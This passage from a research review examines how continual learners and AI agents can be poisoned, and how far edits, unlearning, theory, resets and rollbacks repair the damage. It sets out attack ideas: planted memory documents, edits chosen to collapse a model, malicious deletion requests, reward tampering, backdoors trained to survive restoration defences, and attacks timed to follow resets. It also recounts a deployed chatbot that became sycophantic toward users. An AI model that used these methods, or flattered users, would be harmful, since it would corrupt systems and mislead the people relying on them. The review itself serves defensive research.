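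Repair is much easier if the software records where each memory came from. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) simulated 60 sessions of office work with six current models, planted false information in documents the agents read, and withdrew every malicious document at the end. With source records, none of the planted items that the agents had saved remained in memory. Without them, 67% to 93% remained, depending on the model, because the agents' notes did not list the documents they came from.

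Motwani did not measure how much good memory the clean-up destroyed. Once an agent had read a document, her system attributed everything the agent noted later in that session to the document, including legitimate facts from elsewhere. When the software merged entries, a user's correct statement could also inherit the "untrusted" label of a planted note and later expire. Keeping trusted and untrusted entries separate solved this problem.

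SED's tree of rules could make deletion harder still. When its filing component groups related rules, it can rewrite the broader rule above them to cover the whole group. An operator who deleted only the bad rule might leave its effect in the broader one. Nobody seems to have tested this, but if it happens, removing that effect would require a record of which rules had influenced which others.

### One edited fact can wreck a model

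Damage to weights is harder to isolate, because the same weights contribute to many abilities. Some of the most dramatic examples come from model editing, which changes a particular fact in a model without retraining it. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, found that a single edit could leave a language model unable to write coherent text.

The method responsible, ROME, changes one weight matrix in one layer:

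new matrix = old matrix + *u* *v*ᵀ

Here *u* and *v* are lists of numbers chosen to make the model produce the new fact. For an input *x* to that layer, the edit changes the output by *u* multiplied by the overlap between *v* and *x*. If *u* is very large, this change can outweigh the layer's normal output even when the overlap is small. Yang and colleagues found that the edit had changed the weights far more in a collapsed Llama2-7b model than in a stable one, which fits this explanation, but they did not establish the root cause.

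They measured collapse with perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average of −log *p*)

where *p* is the probability the model gives to each successive token in a human-written text. A perplexity of 37 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 37 equally likely tokens. They counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity exceeded 1,000.

Researchers tested ROME edits from a standard dataset one at a time, applying each to a fresh copy of the model. Of these edits, 77 collapsed GPT-2-XL, 85 collapsed GPT-J and 21 collapsed Llama2-7b. The worst edit raised Llama2-7b's perplexity from 37 to 7,751. The model's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 68% to 0.08%, and its score on two-choice questions about everyday physics fell from 78% to 51%, about the level of guessing.

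Making the difficult edits in sequence was worse, and almost every combination of model and editing method collapsed within 60 edits. By contrast, 107 ordinary edits made with ROME barely changed Llama2-7b's scores. Nobody was attacking these models, but an attacker who knew which edits were difficult could in principle submit them as corrections to a system that turned user corrections into weight edits.

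These results describe early versions of the tools. Later in 2024, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli found that irregularities in ROME's code had caused the collapses after single edits. With their corrected version, they saw no collapse, even over long sequences of edits. An attacker therefore could not count on the same facts causing collapse with a newer editor.

### Malicious requests to forget

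Unlearning methods also change weights on request, in this case to remove the influence of particular training data. A common one is gradient ascent, which reverses the usual learning step:

new weights = old weights + step size × gradient

This increases the model's error on the data it is supposed to forget, and the formula has no stopping point. In the toy network with a single weight, the right answer is 2, the loss is half the squared error and the step size is 0.5. If the weight starts at 2.1, each step multiplies the error by 1.5, so the error grows from 0.1 to about 5.8 after ten steps. In a real network, the same steps also damage answers to other inputs that depend on those weights.

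*Unlearn and Burn* (2024) describes how an attacker can damage an image classifier by submitting requests to unlearn data that it never trained on. An attacker with full knowledge of the model reduced accuracy to 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet. An attacker with much less knowledge reduced it to 8.5% and 1.3%. Both CIFAR-10 figures are below chance. Checks meant to reject false requests could not stop the attack without also blocking legitimate requests.

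The experiments tested gradient ascent and its variants, but not on language models. Some newer methods for language models, such as negative preference optimisation, shrink the updates as the model forgets, which slows this kind of collapse. It is unclear whether anyone has tested these methods against malicious deletion requests.

### Repairing weights is a different problem

Deleting a bad request or example does not undo the weight update it caused, so the operator usually has to go back to an earlier copy of the model. Sometimes an exact record of the update is enough. After a single ROME edit, subtracting the added matrix *u* *v*ᵀ restores the old weight matrix. In ordinary training, each later update depends on the weights that the harmful one left behind, so subtracting the harmful update would not undo its effect on later ones.

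Further training might also repair a collapsed model, perhaps quickly if only one layer is damaged. Yang and colleagues tested what their collapsed models could still do but not how well they could learn, so their results do not show whether the edits destroyed plasticity.

Damage could also move from an agent's memory into its weights. Suppose a bad rule in memory made the agent refuse honest requests in many sessions, and its operator then trains it on those sessions. If the training rewards the refusals, the model may keep refusing after someone deletes the rule. But if the training penalizes refusals that users complained about, it could teach the model to ignore the rule. It is unclear whether anyone has tested this in an agent that learns through both memory and training.

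## When is recovery from poisoned experience provably possible?

Some simple learners provably recover from poisoned experience. The proofs assume that the poison is either a shrinking share of the learner's data or bounded noise that averages out to zero. They also assume that later data keeps correcting whatever the poison distorted. The proofs cover only learners that add up fixed features or keep a separate estimate for each action. These learners cannot lose plasticity the way deep networks can, so the guarantees do not carry over to deep networks.

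### One poisoned task, then clean ones

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, by Yiting Hu and Lingjie Duan, proves when a continual learner can and cannot recover. The learner receives one task after another and keeps no old data. For each task, it chooses the weights *w* that minimise

average loss on the new task + ½ × *H* × (*w* − old weights)²

The higher *H* is, the closer the learner stays to its old weights and the less closely it fits the new task. With many weights, *H* is a matrix that can restrict changes to some combinations of weights more than others. EWC is one version of this rule.

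With a single weight and a squared-error loss, the rule becomes simple arithmetic:

new error = *c* × old error + (1 − *c*) × (noise + poison), where *c* = *H* ÷ (1 + *H*)

Suppose the right weight is 10, the learner has already found it, and *H* is 4, so *c* is 0.8. An attacker adds 20 to the labels of one task. The weight moves a fifth of the way towards 30 and ends up at 14, an error of 4. Each clean task then multiplies the error by 0.8, so it is 3.2 after one clean task, 2.56 after two, and about 0.05 after twenty. If the labels are noisy, an unattacked twin receives the same noise, so the gap between the two weights shrinks at the same rate, and residual damage goes to zero either way.

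How quickly the learner recovers depends on *H*. With *H* fixed at 4, the learner repairs damage quickly but never stops reacting to noise. If *H* grows by one with each task, the weight becomes the plain average of every answer so far. The same poison in the tenth task then causes an error of 2, which falls to 1 by the twentieth task and 0.2 by the hundredth. If *H* starts at 4 for the poisoned task and doubles for every later one, the error never falls below 3.1, however many clean tasks follow. Damage can therefore become permanent if a learner's updates shrink too quickly, although in this example the operator's choice of *H* causes that.

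### The attacker's budget and the four results

Hu and Duan treat attack and defence as a zero-sum game. For each task, the defender picks *H* to minimise the error over all tasks so far. The attacker knows the current weights and the new task's data, and changes that data to maximise the same error.

The attacker can poison only a limited number of tasks, and a budget *M* caps the expected squared size of the changes to any one task. Hu and Duan call an attack unbounded if *M* grows at least as fast as the total number of tasks, *T*, and bounded if it grows more slowly. They also distinguish shifts, which push the data in a consistent direction, from noise that averages to zero.

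| Tasks poisoned | Size of each attack | Kind of poison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share | Bounded | Shift | No guarantee of convergence |
| A fixed share | Unbounded | Shift or noise | No guarantee of convergence |
| A finite number | Unbounded | Shift or noise | Error goes to zero if the learner checks each task against the last |
| A fixed share | Bounded | Noise | Error goes to zero, faster with a specially chosen *H* |

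The two negative results show that on some problems no choice of *H* works. They do not rule out defences outside this family, such as keeping a trusted set of clean examples. They also apply only to attacks that never end. If an attacker shifted a thousand tasks in a row and then stopped, the learner that averages all its answers would still recover, but it would need another thousand clean tasks just to halve the error.

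### Poison that looks like a changed world

Suppose a model predicts house prices, and an attacker raises every reported sale by 5%. The data are the same as if the market had really risen by 5%, so a learner that would adjust to a real rise will also adjust to the false one.

The proof of this uses the one-weight learner. If the product of *c* over all tasks stays above zero, the starting weight always has some effect, so the learner fails to learn the right answer even from clean data. If the product goes to zero, that effect disappears, but when an attacker adds the same amount Δ to every task, the learner's average error goes to Δ. Poisoning a smaller share of tasks causes a smaller but still lasting error. For example, if the attacker added 20 to one task in ten, a learner that averages its answers would settle 2 too high.

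Noise is easier to recover from because the learner can average it out. Averaging over *T* tasks leaves a squared error of about *M* ÷ *T*. If *M* is 100, the squared error is about 0.01 after 10,000 tasks. If *M* grows as fast as *T*, the squared error never goes to zero, and no other way of weighting the tasks does better than an equal average.

Within a fixed budget, the attacker does the most harm by concentrating the noise where the weights are most sensitive to it. Hu and Duan's defence for this case raises *H* in those directions until they are all equally sensitive, which leaves the attacker no weak spot. They prove an upper limit on the error only for a special case in which the set of protected directions stays the same over time. Convergence is "fast" here in the sense of a smaller constant, since the error limit for the older EWC-style rule also shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ *T*.

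### Comparing two successive updates

Rejecting any task that moves the weights too far, the obvious defence against occasional but very large attacks, can prevent recovery. A clean task also causes a large update when it repairs earlier damage, so the learner would reject that task too.

Hu and Duan's task-to-task check solves this by combining the latest two updates so that the effect of everything before them cancels out. For the one-weight learner with a fixed *H*, their score works out as

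score = |latest update − *c* × previous update| ÷ (1 − *c*)

This equals the difference between the answers in the last two tasks. The table applies it to two invented cases where the right weight is 10 and *c* is 0.8.

| Last two tasks | Weight before, between and after | Latest update | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clean, repairing old damage | 25, 22, 19.6 | −2.4 | 0 |
| One clean, then one with 12 added | 10, 10, 12.4 | +2.4 | 12 |

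The latest update is the same size in both cases, but only the attack gets a high score. When the score is too high, the learner discards both tasks and restores the weights it had before them, because the score does not identify which of the two was bad.

With this check, the expected squared error after *T* tasks is at most of the order of

*K*² ÷ (ε × *T*)

where *K* is the number of poisoned tasks and ε is the accepted probability of a false alarm. An attack can slip under the threshold, but only if its squared effect is at most of the order of *T* ÷ ε. By the end, the learner has averaged over *T* tasks, which divides that squared effect by *T*². The *K*² allows for attacks that all push the same way.

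It is unclear how well the guarantee covers a run of matching attacks, because the proof treats each poisoned task's effect on the score separately. If the attacker adds 12 to several tasks in a row, the poisoned tasks match each other, and the score is high only where the run starts and ends.

The experiments do not settle this, because Hu and Duan chose the 10 poisoned tasks at random from 100. On one photo dataset, they trained only a final linear layer on top of a frozen network, and on another they trained a small convolutional network from scratch. The check caught every attack in both, and on the frozen network accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked learner. EWC and iCaRL, which stores old examples, converged more slowly without the check. When the attacker instead added noise to every task, iCaRL did much worse than the methods based on *H*.

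But all 100 tasks were random portions of the same dataset, so the experiments did not test the check on real changes in the world. Such changes would also make neighbouring tasks disagree, and the experiments do not show how often the check would then reject legitimate new learning.

### When the learner chooses its own data

Hu and Duan's learner receives clean tasks whatever state it is in. But a learner that chooses its own actions may never collect the data that would correct it, like the agent in the earlier example that stopped trying action A. The simplest such learner is a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees only that action's reward. Researchers measure its regret, the reward it loses compared with always picking the best action.

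In Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, an attacker sits between the learner and its rewards. One victim is UCB, an algorithm that always picks the action with the highest value of

average reward so far + 3σ × √(log *t* ÷ *N*)

Here *t* is the round, *N* is the number of times the learner has tried the action, and σ is the noise level. The second term is a bonus that makes the learner retry actions it has rarely tried. Whenever the learner tries an action other than the attacker's target, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that action's average reward below the target's by a chosen margin. The learner then tries the other actions less and less often, so the attacker rarely has to act.

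With two actions and a margin of 3σ, the theorem guarantees with high probability that the learner chooses the other action at most about 16 times in a million rounds. The total change to the rewards grows only with log *T*, where *T* is now the number of rounds. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, reduced this growth to √(log *T*) and proved that the total change is close to the smallest possible.

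These attackers stay until the end. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) considers one who leaves before the learner starts. The operator gives UCB a history of past choices and rewards, to which the attacker has added fake records, such as five-star reviews. All later feedback is genuine. The paper proves that, with high probability, enough fake records can make UCB choose the target in every round up to a horizon the attacker picks in advance.

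This proves that damage can outlast an attack, but the attacker needs many fake records when the target is a very bad action. With ten actions, rewards between 0 and 1, σ of one half and a million rounds, the main term of the formula is about 124,000 fake records. The attacker uses about two-thirds of them to make the target look better and the rest to make its rivals look worse. If the target's reward is clearly above the worst possible reward, the attacker needs far fewer records, and the number grows with log *T*.

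UCB would probably recover some time after the horizon. Its bonus for neglected actions keeps growing, so it eventually tries them again and receives their true rewards.

Active arm elimination has no such way to recover. It tries all the actions in turn and permanently drops any that look clearly worse than another. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) point out in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* that an attacker who corrupts roughly the first log *T* rounds can make the algorithm drop the best action. The algorithm then never recovers, even if every later reward is genuine.

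### Giving bad options another chance

A small change makes recovery provable. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) introduces BARBAR, an algorithm that works in increasingly long periods. In each period, it tries the promising actions often and the others a few times, and it never drops an action for good. It bases its choices only on its estimates from the previous period, so the effect of a given corruption fades quickly, shrinking eightfold with each later period in the paper's analysis.

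Let *C* be the total corruption, adding up the largest change to any action's reward in each round. BARBAR's regret is at most of the order of

(number of actions × *C*) + ordinary regret without an attack

The first term does not depend on how long the learner runs. With ten actions and a total corruption *C* of 100, the attack reduces total reward by about 1,000 units, whether the learner runs for ten thousand rounds or ten million. The algorithm doesn't need to know *C* in advance. According to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026), this additive form has become the standard benchmark in the field.

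BARBAR's attacker has to choose each corruption before seeing which action the learner takes. Jun and colleagues' attacker sees the action first, which is an advantage because many algorithms try some actions only rarely and give those results extra weight. If an algorithm tries an action 1% of the time and multiplies the result by 100, an attacker who waits for that moment has the corruption multiplied by 100 too.

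*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) proves a bound on regret against this stronger attacker, even when the true rewards change from round to round. For actions described by *d* features, regret is at most on the order of *d*√*T* + *dC*, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do much better. An attacker whose corruption budget grows only with log *T* therefore could not control such a learner for long. However, the learner has to know *C*, and the version for general sets of actions takes too much computation to be practical.

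None of these guarantees is meaningful if *C* grows in proportion to *T*. The bandit results and Hu and Duan's agree that an attacker who forever pushes a fixed share of the experience in one direction can cause a lasting loss.

### Some rewards are hard to poison

Whether an attack can succeed with little tampering also depends on the environment. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies linear Markov decision processes, where each action brings a reward and affects which situation comes next. Both the rewards and the probabilities of the next situation are weighted sums of features. The attacker wants the agent to follow a target policy, and the tampering counts as small if its total grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

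Whether an attack can succeed with little tampering provably depends on one optimisation problem. The problem is to find altered rewards that make the target action better than every alternative by the largest possible margin, ε, in every situation the target policy reaches. The altered rewards must still be a weighted sum of the same features, with limited weights, and must leave the target actions' own rewards unchanged. Such an attack exists if and only if this margin is above zero.

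The second condition limits how much the attacker has to tamper with rewards, because the attacker changes nothing while the agent chooses the action the attacker wants. Suppose an agent chooses between two adverts and assumes that reward is proportional to length. The short one has length 0.5 and earns 0.5, and the long one has length 1 and earns 1. An attacker who wants the agent to choose the short one cannot make the long one look worse without also lowering the apparent reward per unit of length, and so the short one's apparent reward. If each advert had its own feature, the attacker could lower the long one's reward separately.

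To test the theory, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained networks to find approximately linear features for three simulated control tasks. For each task, they ran 100 versions that the theory classed as vulnerable and 100 as robust. Judged by the agents' final behaviour, attacks succeeded in 97% to 100% of the vulnerable versions and failed in 88% to 93% of the robust ones.

Robustness depends partly on the learned features, so the same task could be vulnerable with one set of features and robust with another, and a deep network changes its features as it learns. The theorem also applies to an attacker who wants to teach one particular policy. Someone who only wants the agent to fail could pick whichever harmful policy is easiest to teach. The theorem does not establish whether the agent would recover after the attack, because the attacker keeps altering rewards whenever the agent strays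 from the target policy.

### Where the guarantees stop

In the one-weight example, a clean task always removes a fifth of the error, whatever poisoned labels came before it. By contrast, after one extreme label silenced the ReLU unit in the earlier example, clean data left its error unchanged. Joudaki and colleagues describe trapping regions that extend this problem to whole networks.

Hu and Duan argue that their results are informative about deep networks because very wide ones can behave almost like linear models during training. This similarity holds only while the weights stay close to their starting values and the features barely change, which rules out dead units and collapsing features. The guarantee fits best where an operator trains only a final linear layer on a frozen network, as Hu and Duan do in one experiment. They leave large networks to future work.

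Even for linear learners, the convergence theorems assume that the attacker can change labels but not inputs. In one of them, *H* grows with the squared size of all the inputs so far. A single input 1,000 times the normal size would add a million to *H*, and the learner would then need about a million ordinary tasks to halve any error that came with it. The error would still go to zero eventually, so a learner that provably recovers in the limit can stay damaged for longer than the product is in use. One huge gradient has a similar effect on AdaGrad.

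The theorem on occasional attacks also assumes that every direction in the data keeps appearing in a constant share of the tasks. Otherwise, the error may never go to zero, even if nobody attacks. The classifiers that Pawlak and colleagues poisoned were in a similar situation, because later tasks never returned to the poisoned classes. The bandit guarantees similarly assume that the learner can always retry an action, which is false in environments where it can't return to an earlier state.

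## Do resets undo the damage, and can an attacker exploit them?

Resets have restored the ability to learn in many networks that had lost it without an attack, but most tests of resets have not involved an attacker. A full reset removes any changes an attacker made to the weights, along with everything useful in them. A reset cannot repair anything it leaves in place, such as poisoned records in a replay buffer or a checkpoint saved after the attack began. An attacker might also attack right after each reset, or trigger resets to make the system lose what it learned from legitimate data.

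### What each reset replaces

The gentlest method, shrink and perturb, changes every weight a little at a time:

new weight = (1 − λ) × old weight + small random noise

With λ = 0.001, a weight that receives no other updates keeps about 37% of its original value after 1,000 repetitions.

Continual backpropagation replaces whole units instead. Jučas (2025), in *Evaluating Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks Trained with Continual Backpropagation*, a bachelor's thesis, gives the running score that determines which units it replaces:

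new utility = η × old utility + (1 − η) × size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights

A unit scores low if it is rarely active or if the next layer hardly uses it. The method gives the lowest-scoring units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, then doesn't replace them again for a while. ReDo, which Sokar and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces units in a similar way but chooses them by the dormancy score described earlier.

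The table compares these methods with larger resets. Its last column is inferred from how the methods work, not from tests with attackers.

| Method | What it replaces | What it keeps | Damage it might miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink and perturb | A little of every weight | Most of what the network has learned | Large errors, until many repetitions wear them down |
| ReDo | Dormant units | All active units | Duplicate units and wrong associations |
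| Continual backpropagation | A few of the least useful units | Units that the network relies on | Harmful units that the network relies on |
| Last-layer reset | The output layer or the last few layers | Features in the earlier layers | Dead or underdeveloped features |
| Full reset | All weights | Stored experience | Poison in that experience |
| Rollback | Everything learned since a checkpoint | Everything learned before it | Poison from before the checkpoint |

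Dohare and colleagues reset their network's output layer before every task, but the network still lost plasticity. ReDo works only if dormant units cause the loss, and the earlier measurements suggest that they often don't.

Partial resets can also cause forgetting. Jučas found that continual backpropagation forgot significantly more than all four methods he compared it with, including ordinary gradient descent and shrink-and-perturb. Resetting only part of each chosen unit, or only units in the first hidden layer, reduced the forgetting and kept plasticity high.

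### Agents that learned again

Nikishin and colleagues provide some of the strongest evidence that resets work. They periodically reset part or all of an agent's networks but kept its replay buffer. The table shows results for soft actor-critic on ten simulated control tasks, with a full reset every 200,000 steps. Scores are average returns over the middle half of the runs, ranked by return.

| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
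|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

Resets helped most where heavy reuse of data had done the most harm. When the agent made only one update per step, it scored lower with resets than without them, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Kastner and colleagues later found the same pattern.

In some of these agents, estimates of future reward grew out of control and did not return to normal even after hundreds of thousands of steps of ordinary training. This happened in a task where the agent had to make a simulated walker stand. The agent earned almost nothing without resets but learned a nearly optimal policy with them.

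How much of the network to reset depended on the agent. For an agent that played Atari games, resetting only the last of five layers worked best, and resetting the whole network noticeably reduced performance. Nikishin and colleagues suggest that much of what this agent learned was in its features, while the control tasks required less feature learning.

More recent work suggests that resets are not always the best way to prevent plasticity loss. The 2026 version of the survey by Klein and colleagues covers about 50 methods and finds that general regularisation techniques often beat methods designed to preserve plasticity. But resets may still be better for repairing damage. Nikishin and colleagues repeated their heavy priming experiment with L2 regularisation at eleven strengths, and none of them saved the agent. *The Kinetics of Training* found that resetting the attention weights restored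 learning in language models.

### Scheduled resets against collapse

Image classifiers that adapt to unlabelled inputs can return to a known good state, the weights they had at release. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested the simplest way to do this, which is to restore the original weights after every 1,000 batches of 64 images and let the classifier start adapting again.

In one benchmark, each run contains 7.5 million images, and one kind of corruption gradually fades out while another fades in. All but one of the existing methods tested on it eventually did worse than a classifier that never adapted. ETA, a version of EATA without the penalty that keeps the weights near their original values, was one of the methods that failed. Adding scheduled resets to ETA prevented this failure.

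Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, argue that a fixed schedule often resets too early or too late, and that a full reset discards too much. Their method resets only when the model's predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes. It averages the model's raw scores over a batch, converts them to class probabilities and measures their concentration, which is their entropy with the sign reversed. Probabilities spread evenly over 1,000 classes give −6.9, and probabilities spread evenly over ten classes give −2.3. If the concentration exceeds its own running average, the method resets a share of the layers, starting from the output:

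share of layers = minimum share + λ × (concentration − running average)

The table shows accuracy at the benchmark's three difficulty levels. The first three rows come from Press and colleagues and the rest from Lim and colleagues.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| ETA with scheduled resets | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |
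| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID with scheduled resets | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID with adaptive, selective resets | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

The timing of resets and the choice of layers to reset both mattered. In a separate comparison on the hard level, the full method reached 21.4% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 17.2% with a fixed schedule and to 16.0% when every reset covered the whole network.

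Neither team tested its method against an attacker. Hoang and colleagues' main test of the resubmission attack covered seven methods, none of which used scheduled full resets.

Su and colleagues attacked two methods with built-in resets. CoTTA restores a random 0.1% of its weights at every step, and its error on CIFAR-100-C stayed between 32% and 34% under every attack in the main comparison. SAR resets when its predictions become extremely confident, but one attack raised its error from 31.6% to 56.1%, which is worse than the 46.2% of a model that did not adapt.

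That attack used images designed to make the model unsure, so it may never have triggered SAR's reset. CoTTA's resistance may also come more from its slow-moving teacher than from its resets. CoTTA collapsed at all three difficulty levels of the long benchmark, which had no attacker.

### Testing each task before keeping it

Pawlak and colleagues propose a rollback defence for classifiers that learn one task after another. The operator saves the weights, trains on the new task and tests whether the task looks poisoned. If it does, the operator restores the saved weights and skips the task.

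The test passes the task's images through the network before and after training and measures how much the average activations have changed. Adding up these changes layer by layer gives a curve that tends to climb more steeply for a poisoned task. To set the alarm threshold, the operator trains on one early task, assumed to be clean, several times with different random seeds to get a range of normal slopes.

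| Threshold, based on slopes for the clean task | Plain attacks caught | Bait attacks caught | Clean tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest slope | 80% | 60% | 2% |
| 90th percentile | 85% | 70% | 2% |
| Highest slope minus the interquartile range | 95% | 70% | 9% |
| 75th percentile | 95% | 80% | 20% |

The plain attack blurs every class in a task. The percentages are consistent with a test of 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned tasks per attack, so the 2% false-alarm rate would be one clean task wrongly flagged.

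When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can lead to discarding more honest tasks than attacks. If 10 of 1,000 tasks contain the bait attack, the strictest threshold in the table would catch six of them and discard about 22 honest tasks. The most sensitive threshold would catch eight and discard about 198.

The defence also depends on a clean early task. If an attacker poisoned that task, the slopes would probably be steeper, which would raise the threshold and let later poison through. But early data are the easiest to protect.

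### Poison in the replay buffer

An agent usually recovers quickly from a reset because it can relearn from its replay buffer. Nikishin and colleagues tested one task where resets brought no lasting benefit, and their agent still returned to its previous performance within a few thousand steps. When they emptied the buffer at each reset, another agent had to learn almost from scratch.

If the buffer contains poisoned records, the agent relearns from them after a reset. Suppose an attacker reversed the rewards in 20,000 of an agent's first 100,000 records. After a full reset, a fifth of the new network's training data would be poisoned. Even with perfect plasticity, the network might learn the wrong behaviour. The reset could even increase the damage, because early training can have an outsized effect on a network, and the reset would repeat that phase with poisoned records in the data.

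How long the problem lasts depends on how many records the buffer keeps. Two of the three kinds of agent that Nikishin and colleagues tested kept every record. In the example, the poison would still make up 2% of such a buffer after a million records. The third kind kept only the latest 100,000, so 100,000 clean steps would remove all the poison. Its resets came every 200,000 steps, so even if the first reset after an attack came before the poison was gone, the buffer would be clean by the next one.

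The adaptive method of Lim and colleagues stores past experience in a less obvious form, as an average of earlier weight values. After a reset, it pulls important weights towards this average to recover useful knowledge. If an attack influenced those earlier values, the method could gradually bring back some of the damage.

The safest repair is to remove the poisoned data before retraining. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a study of text summarisation models, treats removing the detected poison and retraining from scratch as the best recovery a defence can achieve, though this takes much more computing power. Another method in its comparison needs less computation because it divides the data into ten parts, trains a separate model on each and retrains only the models whose parts contained poison. Both methods can remove only the poison that the operator finds.

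It is unclear whether anyone has poisoned a replay buffer, reset the agent and measured how well it recovered. Nikishin and colleagues passed a buffer from a failing agent to a new one, but that buffer held only genuine records.

### Checkpoints that are already poisoned

Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a slow attack. Suppose an operator rejects any update that lowers accuracy by more than one point, and an attacker lowers it by half a point each time. After 20 updates, accuracy has fallen by ten points, even though every update passed the test. At Composer's fastest pace, 20 updates would take about four days.

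Comparing each update with a fixed older version would reveal this decline if the test measures the ability the attacker is damaging. Most release tests measure current performance, so a slow loss of plasticity could go unnoticed. To detect it, the operator would also have to test how well each checkpoint learns a new task.

Keeping detailed records makes a long rollback less wasteful. *PDLRecover* (2025) describes earlier work on federated learning in which the server saves the shared model and every participant's update from each round, then uses them to recover the model after a poisoning attack. A later version stores less and adjusts how far back it goes. These methods are for systems with many contributors, so an agent that learns from one stream would need another way to separate good updates from bad ones.

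In April 2025, OpenAI had to restore an earlier version of a deployed model even though nobody had attacked it. An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI released the update on April 25 and began a rollback three days later, which took about a day to complete.

According to OpenAI, the update did well in offline tests and in a live trial with a small group of users, though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed this had weakened another reward that limited sycophancy. An attacker's crafted feedback would enter a system through the same kind of channel as these ratings.

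The rollback was simple because OpenAI knew which update had caused the problem and still had the version before it. Many users had also noticed the change within days. In a slow attack, the operator would see no sudden change and have no obvious version to restore. It is unclear whether anyone has tested this kind of attack against a learner that uses rollback.

### How often to reset

An operator who does not know when an attack has happened can reset on a schedule. Suppose the system needs *r* steps to relearn after each reset, attacks arrive at random at an average rate of *L* per step, and each one ruins the system until the next reset. With a reset every *T* steps, the system is degraded for roughly this share of the time:

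degraded share ≈ *r* ÷ *T* + *L* × *T* ÷ 2

The first term is the time spent relearning. The second is the time spent damaged, since an attack lands on average halfway between two resets. Frequent resets increase the first term and rare resets increase the second. The total is lowest when

*T* = √(2*r* ÷ *L*)

If relearning after a reset takes 1,000 steps and there is one attack every 50,000 steps on average, the best interval between resets is 10,000 steps. The system is then degraded 20% of the time, half from attacks and half from relearning after resets.

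Resets reduce performance much less when relearning is faster. The classifiers that Press and colleagues studied readapted in about 200 steps. With the same rate of attacks, the best interval between resets would be about 4,500 steps, and performance would be degraded 9% of the time. The 9% figure overstates the harm, because a classifier that has just returned to its original weights still works, only less well than after adapting.

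### Striking just after a reset

The formula does not apply if the attacker knows the reset schedule. An attacker who strikes right after every reset can keep the system degraded almost all the time, whatever the interval. In the example with a 10,000-step interval, this takes five times as many attacks as the random attacker makes.

Resetting more often can still help if each attack takes time. An attacker who repeated Hoang and colleagues' 500-step resubmission attack after every reset would need 5% of the input stream if resets came every 10,000 steps, but half of it if they came every 1,000. If resets came every 250 steps, the attacker could never complete the full attack, though a shorter one might still do some harm.

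Press and colleagues found that resetting more often reduced accuracy only slightly. On the images they used to choose the interval, accuracy was 46.7% with a reset every 1,000 steps, 44.4% with one every 250 and 42.1% with one every 125. The attack and these accuracy figures come from different methods and datasets, so together they only show that shorter intervals could be a practical defence.

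Resetting at random times would make resets harder to predict, but an attacker might still be able to detect one after it happens. Lim and colleagues show that accuracy drops sharply after a full scheduled reset, so an attacker who regularly submits images with known labels could notice the drop and then attack.

Their adaptive method has a different weakness. After each reset, it restarts its running average at a high value to avoid resetting again immediately. An attack during this warm-up period could concentrate the model's predictions further than at other times before triggering another reset. Su and colleagues' poison that spreads errors evenly over the classes might never trigger a reset, because it need not concentrate the predictions.

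An attacker can also plan an attack around the parts of a model that a partial reset leaves unchanged. *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests a defence that moves selected parts of a model back towards their original weights. The strongest attacker it tests simulates the whole defence while planting a backdoor, and trains the backdoor to survive it. This requires control of the training process, which someone who only supplies data lacks. It is unclear whether anyone has tried to make damage to plasticity survive a reset, or to time attacks to follow a learner's resets.

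### Provoking resets to erase honest learning

If unusual data trigger a reset, an attacker can cause one by sending such data. For example, a batch containing only photographs of one class would make a good classifier predict mostly that class, which could trigger a reset under the adaptive method even though the model is working properly.

Lim and colleagues tested the effect of false alarms without an attacker. When they made the method more sensitive, it reset the model more often while the model was adapting correctly, and accuracy improved. They argue that very concentrated predictions produce biased updates, so interrupting these updates helps whether or not the model is about to collapse.

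An attacker who forced this kind of model to reset constantly would do limited damage. A classifier that resets at every step keeps its original weights but can still recalculate its normalisation statistics for each batch. In Press and colleagues' tests, a model that did only this scored 27.9% on the medium level, compared with 38.9% with scheduled resets and 1.1% for ETA without resets. Forcing constant resets would therefore lower the score by about 11 points, much less than the drop from having no resets.

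An agent that has learned something valuable over months loses far more in a reset. If the operator rolls back a whole task whenever it looks suspicious, an attacker might add enough corrupted images to another supplier's batch to get the whole batch discarded. Hu and Duan's task-to-task check, described in the previous section, discards two tasks at a time, so an obviously poisoned task can cause an honest one to be discarded too.

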